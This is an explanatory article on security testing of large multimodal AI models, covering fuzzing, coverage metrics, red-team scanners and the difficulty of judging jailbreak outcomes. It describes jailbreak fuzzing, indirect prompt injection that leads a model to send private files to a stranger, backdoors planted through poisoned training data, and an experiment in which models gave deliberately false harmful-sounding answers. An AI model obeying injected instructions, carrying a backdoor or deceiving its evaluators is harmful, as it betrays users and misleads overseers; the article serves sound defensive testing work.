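# Security testing of very large multimodal AI models

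## Security testing and the models it is now applied to

Security testing means attacking or examining a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses so that the owner can repair them before an attacker uses them. Engineers developed its methods for software that people wrote line by line and whose intended behaviour someone could state. The term now also covers work on large multimodal models, which are neural networks with billions to trillions of learned parameters that take more than one kind of input, such as text, images and sound. Nobody wrote down the behaviour of these models in advance, so it is an open question how much of the older practice still works on them.

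### The parts of a security test

Security testers first decide what to protect. For ordinary software, this is usually confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (they cannot alter it) or availability (the service stays up). The testers then specify the assumed attacker's access and resources, because the same system may withstand a stranger who can only upload files to a website but fail immediately against an employee with the source code.

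The tester then needs a way to generate tests, an oracle and a rule for stopping. A test oracle is whatever determines whether a test passes or fails. The stopping rule is often based on coverage, a measure of how much of the system the tests have exercised. *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, is organised around these parts. In the report, a test case fails if it reveals a vulnerability and passes otherwise, so a successful attack counts as a failed test. After a failure, somebody fixes the fault and runs the test again.

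### The traditional methods, on one bug

FFmpeg is a library that decodes video and image files, and nearly every large service that handles video relies on it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory error that had been in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a common video format, for 16 years. H.264 divides each frame into slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice owns which block of the picture. The table's entries are 16-bit numbers, while the counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no upper limit. The table also uses the value 65,535 to mark blocks that no slice owns. Real video has only a few slices per frame, so slice numbers never reach that value. If a file has 65,536 slices in a single frame, one slice gets the number 65,535, and the decoder takes a nonexistent neighbouring block for a real one,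 writes a few bytes outside the memory set aside for it, and crashes.

In code review, a person reads the source to look for such mistakes. In static analysis, a program examines the code without running it and flags suspicious patterns, such as a 32-bit number stored in a 16-bit slot. To see this bug, a reviewer had to connect a table, a counter and a starting value. The underlying mistake dates from 2003. A 2010 rewrite of the code turned it into a vulnerability, and every reviewer since then had missed it.

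Every fuzzer had missed the flaw too. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated or mutated inputs, here millions of video files, and watching for crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the code each file reaches, and keeps mutating the files that reach new parts. The oracle, the check that decides whether a file has triggered a bug, is unusually reliable here. Testers run the program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops it when it accesses memory out of bounds, and Carlini and colleagues report that they had seen no false positives with this check. But the oracle can only detect a bug if the fuzzer generates a file that triggers it. Isosceles' *The WebP 0day* describes a similar case, a 2023 memory error in the image decoder libwebp. Fuzzers had tested the faulty part of that library extensively, but triggering the error required a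 long run of exactly right data, and one wrong bit made the decoder reject the file harmlessly. *The WebP 0day* suggests that whoever found the flaw probably did so by reading the code.

When a bug doesn't cause a crash, testers can look for it by comparing outputs. In differential testing, they give the same file to two programs that should agree, such as FFmpeg and another H.264 decoder, and treat any disagreement as a suspected bug. As ETSI points out, the reference program has errors of its own, so testers can report false bugs or miss real ones. Metamorphic testing needs only one program and a known relation between its outputs. In ETSI's example, a tester can check that sin(x) = sin(x + 2π) without knowing the correct value of either side. For a video decoder, moving the same compressed stream from one container format to another should leave every decoded pixel unchanged.

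A penetration test is a time-limited, authorised attempt to break into a system, which produces a list of flaws to fix. Testers hired to break into a video site would upload malicious files and see how much access they could gain by crashing the decoder. This bug would probably not gain them much, because Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

Formal verification is the most ambitious of the traditional methods. It involves trying to prove mathematically that a stated property holds for every possible input, in this case that the decoder never writes outside its own memory. A proof attempt would get stuck at the slice counter, since nothing in the code limits it, and the stuck step would point to the bug. Unlike fuzzing, a proof covers files that no one has tried, but someone has to write the property down exactly.

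Researchers at Anthropic found the bug with a mixture of these methods. They prompted the company's language model Claude Mythos Preview to look for a vulnerability, and the model read through the source code and ran the program to check its hypotheses. Several hundred runs over FFmpeg, which cost roughly ten thousand dollars, also found several other important vulnerabilities. A programmer could repair the H.264 flaw by widening the table's entries or capping the counter. The programmer can then test the repair by decoding the offending file again, and can explain from the code why no other file will cause the same collision.

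### How a large multimodal model works

A language model operates on tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it predicts which token is likely to come next. A multimodal model also turns pictures and sound into tokens. The ERNIE Team's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Baidu that places text, images, video and audio in one sequence and runs it all through one network. The model's visual front end divides an image into small patches, computes a list of numbers for each, and merges each group of four adjacent patches into one token. For video, it merges sixteen patches spread over four neighbouring frames into one token.

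These models handle sound similarly. The audio tokenizer of *LongCat-Next* (2026), another model that handles language, vision and audio in one framework, compresses the waveform to 12.5 time steps per second, so ten seconds of speech take up 125 steps. The survey *From Models to Systems* (2026) describes the general method. A converter turns the continuous signal into discrete indices, developers interleave these with text tokens, and the model trains on the mixture with a single objective, predicting the next token. Some developers instead attach separate image or sound generators to a language model they have already trained.

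The parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the network. At each layer, the network combines a token's list of numbers with the parameters and with information from the other tokens, then passes the result on. During training, the network is shown enormous amounts of data, and each parameter is repeatedly adjusted slightly in the direction that would have made the correct next token more probable. The developers choose the data, the objective and the architecture, but the training process sets the value of each parameter. ERNIE 5.0 has about a trillion parameters, but a routing mechanism sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, so under 3% of the parameters are active for any one token. The routing depends on the token's numerical representation, regardless of whether the token came from a picture or a sentence.

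The network's output is a score z for every token in the vocabulary. The software around it converts the scores into probabilities, commonly with the formula

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T, the temperature, is a setting. It then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. With T close to zero the highest-scoring token nearly always wins. Developers usually set T higher, because always taking the likeliest token tends to produce flat and repetitive text. The result is that the same question can produce different answers on different tries, and a tester who sees one harmless answer has seen one draw.

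After this first stage of training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. They also train it to decline harmful requests at this stage. These refusals are one of the model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop misuse, which also include input and output filters, account checks and monitoring. Which safeguards matter depends on the attacker. For a person who can only send prompts, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists refusal training, rate limits, output filters and abuse monitoring. For someone who controls a web page or email that the model will later process, it lists different measures, including labels for where content came from, lists of approved sources and tight limits on the model's permissions.

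### Jailbreaks, injections, backdoors and success rates

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The attacker is typically the user, and the target is the developer's policy.

In a prompt injection, the user may be the victim. Somebody hides instructions in content that the model processes, such as a web page or an image, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call this indirect prompt injection, and use "prompt injection" for any attack in which a model or application treats an attacker's content as instructions. Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap, since hidden instructions can carry a jailbreak. But an injection can also do harm without producing forbidden text, for example by making the model send private files to a stranger.

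A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The usual way to plant one is to poison the training data. Debar, Laskov and colleagues (2024) note in *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models*, the report of a working group at a Dagstuhl computer-science seminar, that developers train base models on huge public datasets into which an attacker can slip chosen examples. These are likely to remain a small share of the data, which makes it hard to damage a model's behaviour in general but leaves attacks on specific contexts feasible. The trigger can be an ordinary feature of the input, such as its sentiment, an unusual turn of phrase or a comment in a piece of code, in which case an innocent user can set it off by accident.

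Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts judged to have succeeded, for a stated set of attacks, number of tries and judge. Changing any of these three can change the rate. For example, if an attack works on 5% of single tries and the tries are independent, an attacker allowed ten tries against the same model has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of succeeding at least once.

### What differs, and what carries over

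ETSI gives four reasons why security testing of AI needs different approaches. The most general is that learned systems differ from programmed ones in ways that affect their security and how to test it. A tester can point to the faulty line of code in a program like FFmpeg, but a learned model has no such line.

ETSI also discusses non-determinism, and has in mind systems that keep learning while in use, so their security can decay and the same input can give different results at different times. This only partly describes today's large models. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) observes that a model's internal knowledge is effectively fixed once training ends. Its variability comes from sampling, the conversation so far and the documents the application supplies, and a new version can change everything at once.

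ETSI also names the test oracle problem, which is that assigning a verdict is harder when nobody knows all the expected results beforehand. Because data shapes a learned system's behaviour, ETSI would test the training data as well as the model. Debar and colleagues consider it impractical to inspect or curate such data at web scale.

The ETSI report is deliberately limited to machine-learning components. It leaves out integration testing but acknowledges that testers must also examine how a component works with the rest of the system. Its catalogue of attacks focuses heavily on image classifiers, which return one label from a fixed list and are much easier to grade than a model that writes paragraphs.

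Ma and colleagues divide the system into three layers. The system shell is the ordinary software around the model: interfaces, file handling, calls to outside tools, retries and timeouts. The prompt orchestration layer assembles the model's input from the user's words, the developer's instructions, retrieved documents and earlier turns. The inference core holds the parameters, the sampling procedure and the safety mechanisms. Traditional tests and access control apply directly to the shell. Their aims still apply in the prompt layer, but testers have to restate them. For example, a regression test, which checks that a change has not broken what used to work, can no longer require identical output. For a model that generates code, Ma and colleagues suggest writing 100 descriptions of the same function in different words and requiring at least 95% of the results to work. They think the core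 needs a different kind of probabilistic evaluation. They add that many faults arise between layers, as when a formatting error in the shell garbles the prompt and causes abnormal output.

The software around the model still needs conventional security testing, as a flaw published in February 2026 shows. The flaw was in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on a server. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, a user who sent vLLM an invalid image got back an error message that revealed a memory address. This cut the number of guesses needed to defeat a standard protection, the random placement of data in memory, from 4 billion to about eight. An attacker could combine the leak with a memory error in a JPEG2000 image decoder to run their own code on the server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes how sending a malicious video link was enough to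 do this, and the default installation required no login. The attack used a multimodal input but did not depend on the model's learned behaviour. It exploited a file-parsing bug of the same kind as the one in FFmpeg, with an ordinary identifier, a known range of affected versions and a fix in version 0.14.1.

### The argument against testing the core

The dispute is about the inference core. The differences above support an eight-premise argument that the kind of security testing that works on FFmpeg cannot establish that a large multimodal model is secure.

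1. No set of tests can cover the inputs. Ma and colleagues describe the input space as open and "semantically unbounded", and coverage of code says little about a system whose behaviour is not in its code.
2. There is no dependable verdict. One question may have many acceptable answers, and whether an answer is harmful can depend on culture, law and context. Nothing plays the part that AddressSanitizer plays for memory errors.
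3. Nobody can read the weights. A reviewer who opens the file finds numbers, so code review and static analysis have nothing to work on, and a backdoor could sit there unnoticed.
4. Proof does not scale. ETSI warns that for large networks it can be computationally infeasible to establish robustness across all inputs, even for the simple property that a small change to the input leaves the output nearly the same.
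5. Some behaviour is not foreseen. Abilities appear during large-scale training that no developer specified, and a tester cannot write a test for something that has not occurred to anyone.
6. More input types open more routes. Every modality brings its own ways to hide an instruction or disturb the network, and the combinations multiply. Errors that start in one modality can grow, or disappear from view, as they pass through the system.
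7. Attackers adapt. A fixed set of tests measures resistance to yesterday's attacks, while a real opponent studies the responses and adjusts the next attempt.
8. Nobody can confirm a fix. Further training may stop the one prompt that the tester reported and leave its paraphrases working, or weaken the model somewhere else, and no line of code exists from which to show that the flaw has gone.

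## How much of a model a set of tests covers

The first premise of the argument against testing the core was that no set of tests can cover every input. Testers of ordinary software can't try every input either, and they often stop once their tests have run enough of the code. The question is whether testers can measure something comparable in a model.

### Coverage in written software

Code coverage is the share of a program's code that runs during a set of tests. Testers may count statements or branches (both outcomes of every "if"). A fault in a statement can't show up unless that statement runs. Tests that cover more statements are therefore more likely to find a fault, as *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) notes.

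Coverage-guided fuzzing searches for inputs that make a program take new branches. The tester builds the program with extra instructions that record each branch it takes, and supplies a few valid files as seeds. The fuzzer changes a seed at random, for example by flipping some bits or splicing in part of another file, and runs the program on the result. It keeps the changed file as a new seed only if the program takes a new branch. The fuzzers American Fuzzy Lop and libFuzzer work this way. According to ETSI, such tools mostly mutate raw bytes without any model of the file format.

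A fuzzer searches much faster if it keeps inputs that are partly right. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that misbehaves only on the 32-bit input 0xdeadbeef. A random guess has a one in 4.3 billion chance of hitting it. If the program checks the four bytes one after another, each in its own branch, a correct first byte reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps that byte and moves on to the second. Trying the values of each byte in order then takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries. If the program instead compares the whole number at once, a partly correct guess reaches no new branch, and the fuzzer has to guess all four bytes together.

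Fully covered code can still have bugs. Ordinary video runs the slice-table code in FFmpeg, so a coverage report would have marked the faulty lines as tested, even though no test had used the one slice number that causes the crash. Low coverage is more informative because it shows which code the tests haven't run.

### The size of the input space

A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible versions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values, each with 256 levels, so there are 256^150,528, or about 10^362,500, possible images. A tester who had run a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10²⁷ tests.

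Numbers this large don't by themselves rule out useful testing. A one-megabyte video file has about 10^2,408,000 possible contents, yet people test video decoders. They can because the inputs fall into classes, and the code treats all inputs within a class alike. For example, a ticket program that charges half price below the age of 18 contains one comparison. Every age below 18 takes one path through the code, and every age from 18 up takes the other. Testing 17 and 18 exercises both classes and the boundary between them. Testers call this division into classes equivalence partitioning, and they can identify the classes from the code or the specification.

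A model has no such comparison to read. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" left its answer unchanged, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reversed it. Pei and colleagues found a driving network that correctly turned left on one image but turned right into the guardrail on a slightly darker copy. Models treat most similar inputs alike, or they would be useless, but nobody can say in advance where the exceptions are. One passed test is therefore weak evidence of how the model will handle similar inputs.

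There may still be usable classes inside the network. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, gave Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 7 billion parameters, 200 queries of each of four types: ordinary questions, paraphrases of them, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a jailbreak attached. They then grouped the queries by the network's internal numbers. Near the start of the network, the plain harmful requests and the jailbreaks fell into one group. They had separated by the last layers, while the ordinary questions stayed grouped with their paraphrases throughout. The internal numbers therefore carry some information about the type of request, which a coverage measure could try to use.

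### Neuron coverage and its relatives

Measuring code coverage on a neural network is pointless, since nearly the same lines of arithmetic run for every input. Pei and colleagues found that one random input was often enough to run 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. A neuron here is one of the units in a layer, and its activation φ(n, x) is the number it computes when the network receives input x. Their proposal was to count neurons instead of statements. For a set of tests T, a set of neurons N and a threshold t,

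NC(T, t) = |{n ∈ N : φ(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|.

ETSI attributes the formula to Pei and colleagues but prints it with "for all x" in place of "for at least one x". Under that version a neuron counts only if every test activates it, so adding a test could never raise coverage and would often lower it. Pei and colleagues instead count the neurons that a set of inputs activates, and generate further inputs to reach more of them. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) states the usual reading, that a neuron counts once at least one test case has activated it.

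A neuron that barely crosses the threshold counts as much as one that fires at full strength. K-multisection neuron coverage is finer. The tester records the lowest and highest activation of each neuron over the training data, cuts that range into k equal sections, S(n, 1) to S(n, k), and counts the sections that the tests reach:

KMNC(T, k) = Σₙ |{i : φ(n, x) ∈ S(n, i) for at least one x ∈ T}| / (k · |N|).

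A related measure, neuron boundary coverage, counts activations that fall outside the training range altogether.

Surprise adequacy scores a single test by how unlike the training data it is. The tester lists the activations of the chosen neurons for input x, which gives the activation trace α(x), and estimates how densely the traces of the m training inputs crowd around it:

LSA(x) = −log f(x), where f(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ)).

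K is a bell-shaped function that is largest at zero, so a trace close to many training traces gets a high density f and a low surprise. ETSI also describes a version that needs less computation and is based on distances between traces, but it uses the class the network predicts for the input, and a model that writes paragraphs doesn't predict a class.

A toy model with four neurons shows what the first two measures leave out. Its neurons respond to questions, food, numbers and politeness. Activations run from 0 to 1, and the threshold is 0.5.

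| Request | Question | Food | Numbers | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg? | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Please translate this poem. | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| What is 17 times 4? | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Each neuron exceeds 0.5 at least once, so neuron coverage is 100%. (With ETSI's "for all" it would be zero.) K-multisection coverage with k = 2 is also 100%, because each neuron has been in both the lower and the upper half of its range. But none of the tests so far includes a harmful request. If a tester now asks how much poison to put in somebody's dinner, the activations might be 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1. This is the first test that matters for security, but both scores stay at 100%.

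The poison request activates a new combination of neurons. Four neurons have 2⁴ = 16 on-off combinations, and the three harmless requests used three of them. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite problem when they counted combinations in a real network. Although they recorded only the most active neuron in each layer, 1,500 ordinary queries produced 1,500 different patterns in the attention layers of Llama-2, which combine information from different tokens. The count rose by 33.0% when they added 500 paraphrases and by 33.3% when they added 500 jailbreaks, so a tester can't rely on it levelling off to decide when to stop.

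ETSI compares k-multisection coverage to equivalence partitioning, but adds that the sections "have no semantics". The ticket program treats all ages above 18 the same way, but the inputs that put neuron 4,017 in the third section of its range may have nothing meaningful in common.

### Whether coverage predicts faults

Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in 2020 that increasing neuron coverage in tests of image classifiers produced images that looked less natural and exposed fewer defects. ETSI, citing Dong and colleagues, warns testers not to use these metrics alone, because they are not enough to make a network more robust. It suggests setting a robustness target before testing begins and stopping when the target is met.

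The best evidence in favour of coverage on language models comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tested OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Pythia-12B and Gemma-2-27B-it. They measured coverage on 1,500 ordinary queries, then added either 500 paraphrases or 500 jailbreaks. In the attention layers, the paraphrases raised neuron coverage by 3.16% on average and the jailbreaks by 15.23%. This is roughly how a coverage measure should behave, since it should rise little for repeated queries and more for attacks.

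But the jailbreaks also differed from the ordinary queries in their unusual templates and instructions, which may have caused the jump in coverage. Two of Zhou and colleagues' results suggest this. Harmful requests without a jailbreak raised coverage by only about 6% on average across their four models. Coverage also jumped in OPT and Pythia, which had no safety training for a jailbreak to defeat, and Zhou and colleagues mention the unusual templates as a possible reason in those two models.

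Ren and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other, though with ordinary errors rather than jailbreaks. They applied seven coverage criteria to models with 12 million to 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned for tasks such as classifying news. Starting from 5,000 inputs that a model handled correctly, they added either altered copies that made it fail or similarly altered copies that did not. Both additions raised coverage on most criteria, and the failing copies raised it by only 0.32% more than the harmless ones, so coverage responded almost entirely to the novelty of the inputs. The gap was sometimes wider. On the models built like GPT, neuron coverage at a high threshold rose by 4.1 percentage points with the failing copies and 1.9 with the harmless ones. But on the same models, neuron boundary coverage, which is supposed to catch outliers, rose by 22.1 points with the failing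 copies and 21.6 with the harmless ones.

Ren and colleagues also show that a coverage percentage means little by itself. On the same set of correctly handled inputs, Llama-2's neuron coverage was 96.6% at a threshold of 0.25, 60.3% at 0.5 and 37.1% at 0.75. BERT, a much smaller model, reached 100% at the lowest threshold before anyone had added an error. Zhou and colleagues had to set the threshold at 0.1 for their smallest model and 50 for their largest. There is no principle for choosing the right threshold, so testers cannot use "90% coverage" as a rule for when to stop.

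The measures do better at comparing sets of tests. Ren and colleagues built sets of known diversity, for example by making thousands of small variations on a few texts, and the measures ranked the sets correctly in 44 of 56 cases. Zhou and colleagues used the rise in coverage to distinguish 500 jailbreaks from 500 paraphrases, with average accuracies of 84% to 91% on three models. A tester without time to run every prompt could use coverage to drop near-duplicates.

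Coverage is also hard to measure on large models because it takes so much storage and computation. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal states for 8,000 queries. They ruled out k-multisection coverage and surprise adequacy as too slow, because both require running the training data through the model. Ren and colleagues were able to include k-multisection coverage, presumably because their task datasets were small. Both studies used only text, and their largest model has 27 billion parameters, compared with about a trillion in ERNIE 5.0. Neither study shows that coverage works on a large multimodal model, and the results on smaller models give little reason to expect that it would.

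### Fuzzers and scanners for language models

Fuzzing needs a way to change inputs and a signal for choosing which changes to keep. The signal does not have to be coverage, and fuzzing tools for neural networks differ mainly in which signal they use.

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) applies coverage-guided software fuzzing to neural networks almost unchanged. Its fuzzer adds noise to an image, runs the network and compares the activations with those from earlier inputs. If the nearest earlier activations are more than a set distance away, the fuzzer counts the input as new coverage and keeps it. One of its oracles checks for "not a number", the value a program produces when a calculation has no defined result. This identifies a failure as clearly as a crash does, but it doesn't detect harmful advice, which a model can give without any arithmetic error.

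GPTFuzzer, from 2023, starts with jailbreak templates written by people. A language model rephrases, shortens, extends or combines them. The fuzzer then inserts a harmful question and sends the result to the target, and a classifier judges the answer. Templates that succeed become seeds for the next round. The search relies only on the target's answers, so the tester needs no access to the weights. But a refusal gives the fuzzer little information about how to improve a template, much as a program that compares all 32 bits at once gives no sign of a partial match.

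Neuron coverage could in principle guide the search for inputs that make a model fail. Zhou and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using five jailbreaks as seeds and GPT-4 to rewrite them. They compared keeping the rewrite that raised coverage most with keeping one at random. The coverage-guided version produced 6 successful jailbreaks in the first round and 32 in the fifth, compared with 2 and 12 for the random version. Zhou and colleagues call this a preliminary exploration. They tested only one model and did not compare coverage guidance with the obvious alternative, a search guided by jailbreak success. Ren and colleagues found a much smaller benefit on their task models. Coverage guidance increased the number of error-causing inputs by 4.56% according to their abstract, and by 3.35% according to their introduction.

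Scanners are a simpler kind of test. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) recommends garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA, to a team that has just built a chatbot and wants to know whether anyone can jailbreak it. The user chooses which probes to run on the model, and each probe sends prompts aimed at one weakness, such as prompt injection. Detectors then check the replies. This is closer to a virus scan than to fuzzing, because most of the prompts exist before the scan starts. A scan takes few resources, is repeatable, and identifies a model that is vulnerable to published attacks.

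A clean scan shows only that the prompts it used failed on those tries. Fuzzers go further from the known attacks, but they still start from seeds that someone supplied and tend to find variants of them. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) cites work in which the performance of input and output filters varied drastically with the style of jailbreak. A fuzzer with seeds in one style may therefore test that style well and leave the others untested.

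### Covering a list instead of the network

The alternative is to list the kinds of harm, the attack techniques, and the contexts, such as languages and input types, that the tests ought to cover. Coverage is then the share of the list that the testers have tried. S-Eval, one of the benchmarks in Srivastava and colleagues' review, divides risks into eight dimensions with more than 100 sub-risks and generates tests for them in two languages. ASTRAL, another tool in the review, automatically writes new prompts to satisfy black-box coverage criteria of this kind and uses a language model to judge the answers. It exposed substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed sets of prompts.

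Each entry on such a list has a meaning, unlike a section of a neuron's range. A tester can report that nobody has tried spoken requests in Hindi about weapons, and the model's owner can decide whether that matters. The tester doesn't need the model's weights and can use the same list on the next model.

With 100 harms, 20 attack techniques, 10 languages and 3 input types, there are 60,000 combinations, and trying each one ten times takes 600,000 tests. Software testers often settle for covering every pair of choices at least once, which here takes at least 100 × 20 = 2,000 tests. This smaller set can miss failures that depend on three or more choices. Attackers have no reason to limit themselves to two, and the research organisation FAR.AI tests with a set of combined attack techniques.

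Ticking an entry is also weaker than covering a class in software, because two prompts under the same heading may get opposite answers, whereas the ticket program provably treats ages 18 and 50 alike. Testing more prompts helps to a degree. If 300 prompts drawn at random from some source all fail to cause harm, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of prompts from that source would succeed, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But this estimate doesn't cover an attacker's prompts, which are chosen because they work and may come from another source.

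The more basic weakness is that the list holds only what the people who wrote it thought of. According to Srivastava and colleagues, JailBench, a benchmark with its own Chinese hierarchy of risks, uncovered deep safety flaws that English-centred datasets had missed. A team that had completed an English list would have reported full coverage with those flaws still in the model. One way to check a list is to have people with a different background write a second one independently, then see how many of its findings the first would have missed. If there are many, the first list was far from complete, but finding few doesn't show that it was complete, because both groups may have failed to foresee the same behaviours.

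Activations might be more useful here than as a score. A tester with access to the weights could store the activation traces of all the prompts tried so far, then flag any prompts from real users whose traces lie far from all the stored ones. A person would then decide whether the list needs a new entry. This method avoids running the training data through the model, the step that made surprise adequacy too slow for Zhou and colleagues. But it would probably raise many false alarms, because in Ren and colleagues' experiments a harmless misspelling produced activations almost as unusual as an error did.

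## Deciding whether a test has passed or failed

The second premise of the argument against testing the core was the oracle problem. A model has no equivalent of AddressSanitizer to flag failures automatically. When it answers a request for a dangerous recipe, the tester gets only text, and someone has to decide whether that text is harmful, useless or half right.

### A vague rule, a varying answer and missing expertise

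Suppose a tester asks a model how to steal card data, and the model explains how to protect it instead. The reply isn't quite a refusal, but it wouldn't help a thief much. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) measured how much such borderline rulings matter, using 900 answers from one model. Labelling replies like this one as evasions rather than refusals raised the share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points. Together with two other labelling decisions, it raised the share from 42.3% to 58.7% for the same answers. A more exact labelling rule would remedy this vagueness.

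Even with a clear rule, results can vary between runs, so testers need to repeat both the tests and the judgments. Because of sampling, the target model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. If the judge is also a model, its verdicts vary too. Bin Safi had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the same answers three times, and the three verdicts differed for 12.1% of them.

Some verdicts need expertise. To a layperson, a recipe for a dangerous chemical with one wrong ingredient looks much like a correct one, and making the chemical to find out would be unsafe. The tester needs a chemist or a reliable reference to check the recipe. Averaging ten verdicts from a judge who doesn't know chemistry makes the result more consistent but doesn't correct the errors caused by that lack of knowledge.

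### The available oracles

The oracle that needs the least computation is keyword matching, for example searching the answer for "I cannot help with that". It always gives the same result for the same text, but it can misclassify an answer that contains an apology followed by the instructions, or a refusal in words that are not on the list. It also counts gibberish as a successful attack, because gibberish contains no refusal.

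Human annotators understand what they read, but they are slow and don't always agree. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers on a five-point scale of harm. They labelled 2,370 themselves and hired people who had passed a ten-example quiz to label the rest. To avoid needing expert labellers, they asked whether the model had complied, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful. When they reviewed 90 assignments by hand, they agreed with the hired labellers on 95%. Bin Safi's volunteers agreed with each other on 85% of the shared answers from one model and 79% from another. Showing annotators a model judge's verdict draws them towards it, and *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of invented product recommendations, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict.

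An expert can write a rubric once, and judges without that expertise can then use it to grade many answers. For example, a chemist could list the steps that any working synthesis must contain, and a judge who knows no chemistry could check an answer for each of them. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GuidedBench, which has a separate human-written rubric for each case, reduced the variance between judges by at least 76%. But somebody has to write a rubric for every request, and the rubric may miss an answer that achieves the same result by a method the expert didn't list.

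Differential testing can compare two models, such as the current and previous versions of one product, and the tester reads only the cases where one refused and the other complied. As with video decoders, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, and two models trained on similar data may share a weakness that the comparison would miss. Schwinn and colleagues found shared errors among model judges, with four judges nearly unanimous and consistently wrong about the answers to some harmful requests. When all the other judges had got an answer wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%.

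In a metamorphic test of refusals, a model that refuses a request should also refuse a polite paraphrase of it. ETSI considers it challenging to find relations that are both expressive and representative. Rewording a request can change its meaning, so a different answer may be correct. A model that complies with both versions passes the test, even if it should have refused both. Answers also vary between runs, so the tester should compare refusal rates over several runs rather than two single answers.

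Wu and colleagues applied metamorphic testing to judges, using 137 how-to procedures from the website WikiHow. They shuffled the steps of each procedure in two ways. The harmless shuffle kept every necessary order, while the damaging one broke at least one dependency, such as by using a tool before installing it. A good judge should keep its verdict after the harmless shuffle and often change it after the damaging one. A model simply asked for a verdict changed 26.6% of its positive verdicts after the harmless shuffle and 71.9% after the damaging one. A judge using the rubric from StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, changed 0% and 1.5% respectively. It would have scored perfectly on a test that used only harmless shuffles, because it hardly responds to the order of steps. A metamorphic test should therefore also include changes that ought to alter the verdict.

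### How often model judges are wrong

Most large-scale testing uses a second model as the judge because it is much cheaper than human reviewers and more flexible than keyword matching. The judge model's errors depend on the kind of answer it is judging.

Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT to handle "empty jailbreaks", answers that don't refuse but contain nothing useful. According to Bin Safi's summary of their result, coarser judges overstated attack success on such answers. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras and colleagues showed that an answer's style could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points.

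The 2026 measurements also show that a judge can do well on ordinary answers and badly on unusual ones. Wu and colleagues compared several judging methods, all run on Gemini 3 Flash, on 262 ordinary answers with human labels and 154 unusual ones. The unusual answers came from an earlier experiment in which models gave deliberately false but harmful-sounding answers instead of refusing.

| Judging method | Accuracy on 262 human-labelled answers | Share of 154 deliberately false answers counted as successful attacks |
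|---|---|---|
| Model asked for a verdict | 87.0% | 57.8% |
| The same, with web search | 86.3% | 57.1% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| JADES (splits the request into weighted sub-questions) | 81.3% | 79.2% |
| SEAV (Wu and colleagues' own method) | 91.6% | 42.2% |

The StrongREJECT rubric was the most accurate on the ordinary answers and the least accurate on the false ones. SEAV breaks an answer into steps, looks up each step on the web, checks the order of the steps and then scores whether someone could follow the procedure. It takes about eight model calls and five searches per answer, and costs roughly $200 per 1,000 answers. Wu and colleagues ran it on answers that four public benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks, and it rejected 51.0% of the answers from one benchmark, 34.7% from another, 22.1% from a third and none from the fourth.

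These figures aren't exact error rates, because nobody independently checked that the 154 answers were false, and people hadn't confirmed SEAV's rejections. The right verdict also depends on the purpose of the test. A wrong recipe for a weapon shows that the refusal training failed, even if the attacker gained nothing usable. Wu and colleagues accept this and offer SEAV as an addition to refusal-based scoring rather than a replacement.

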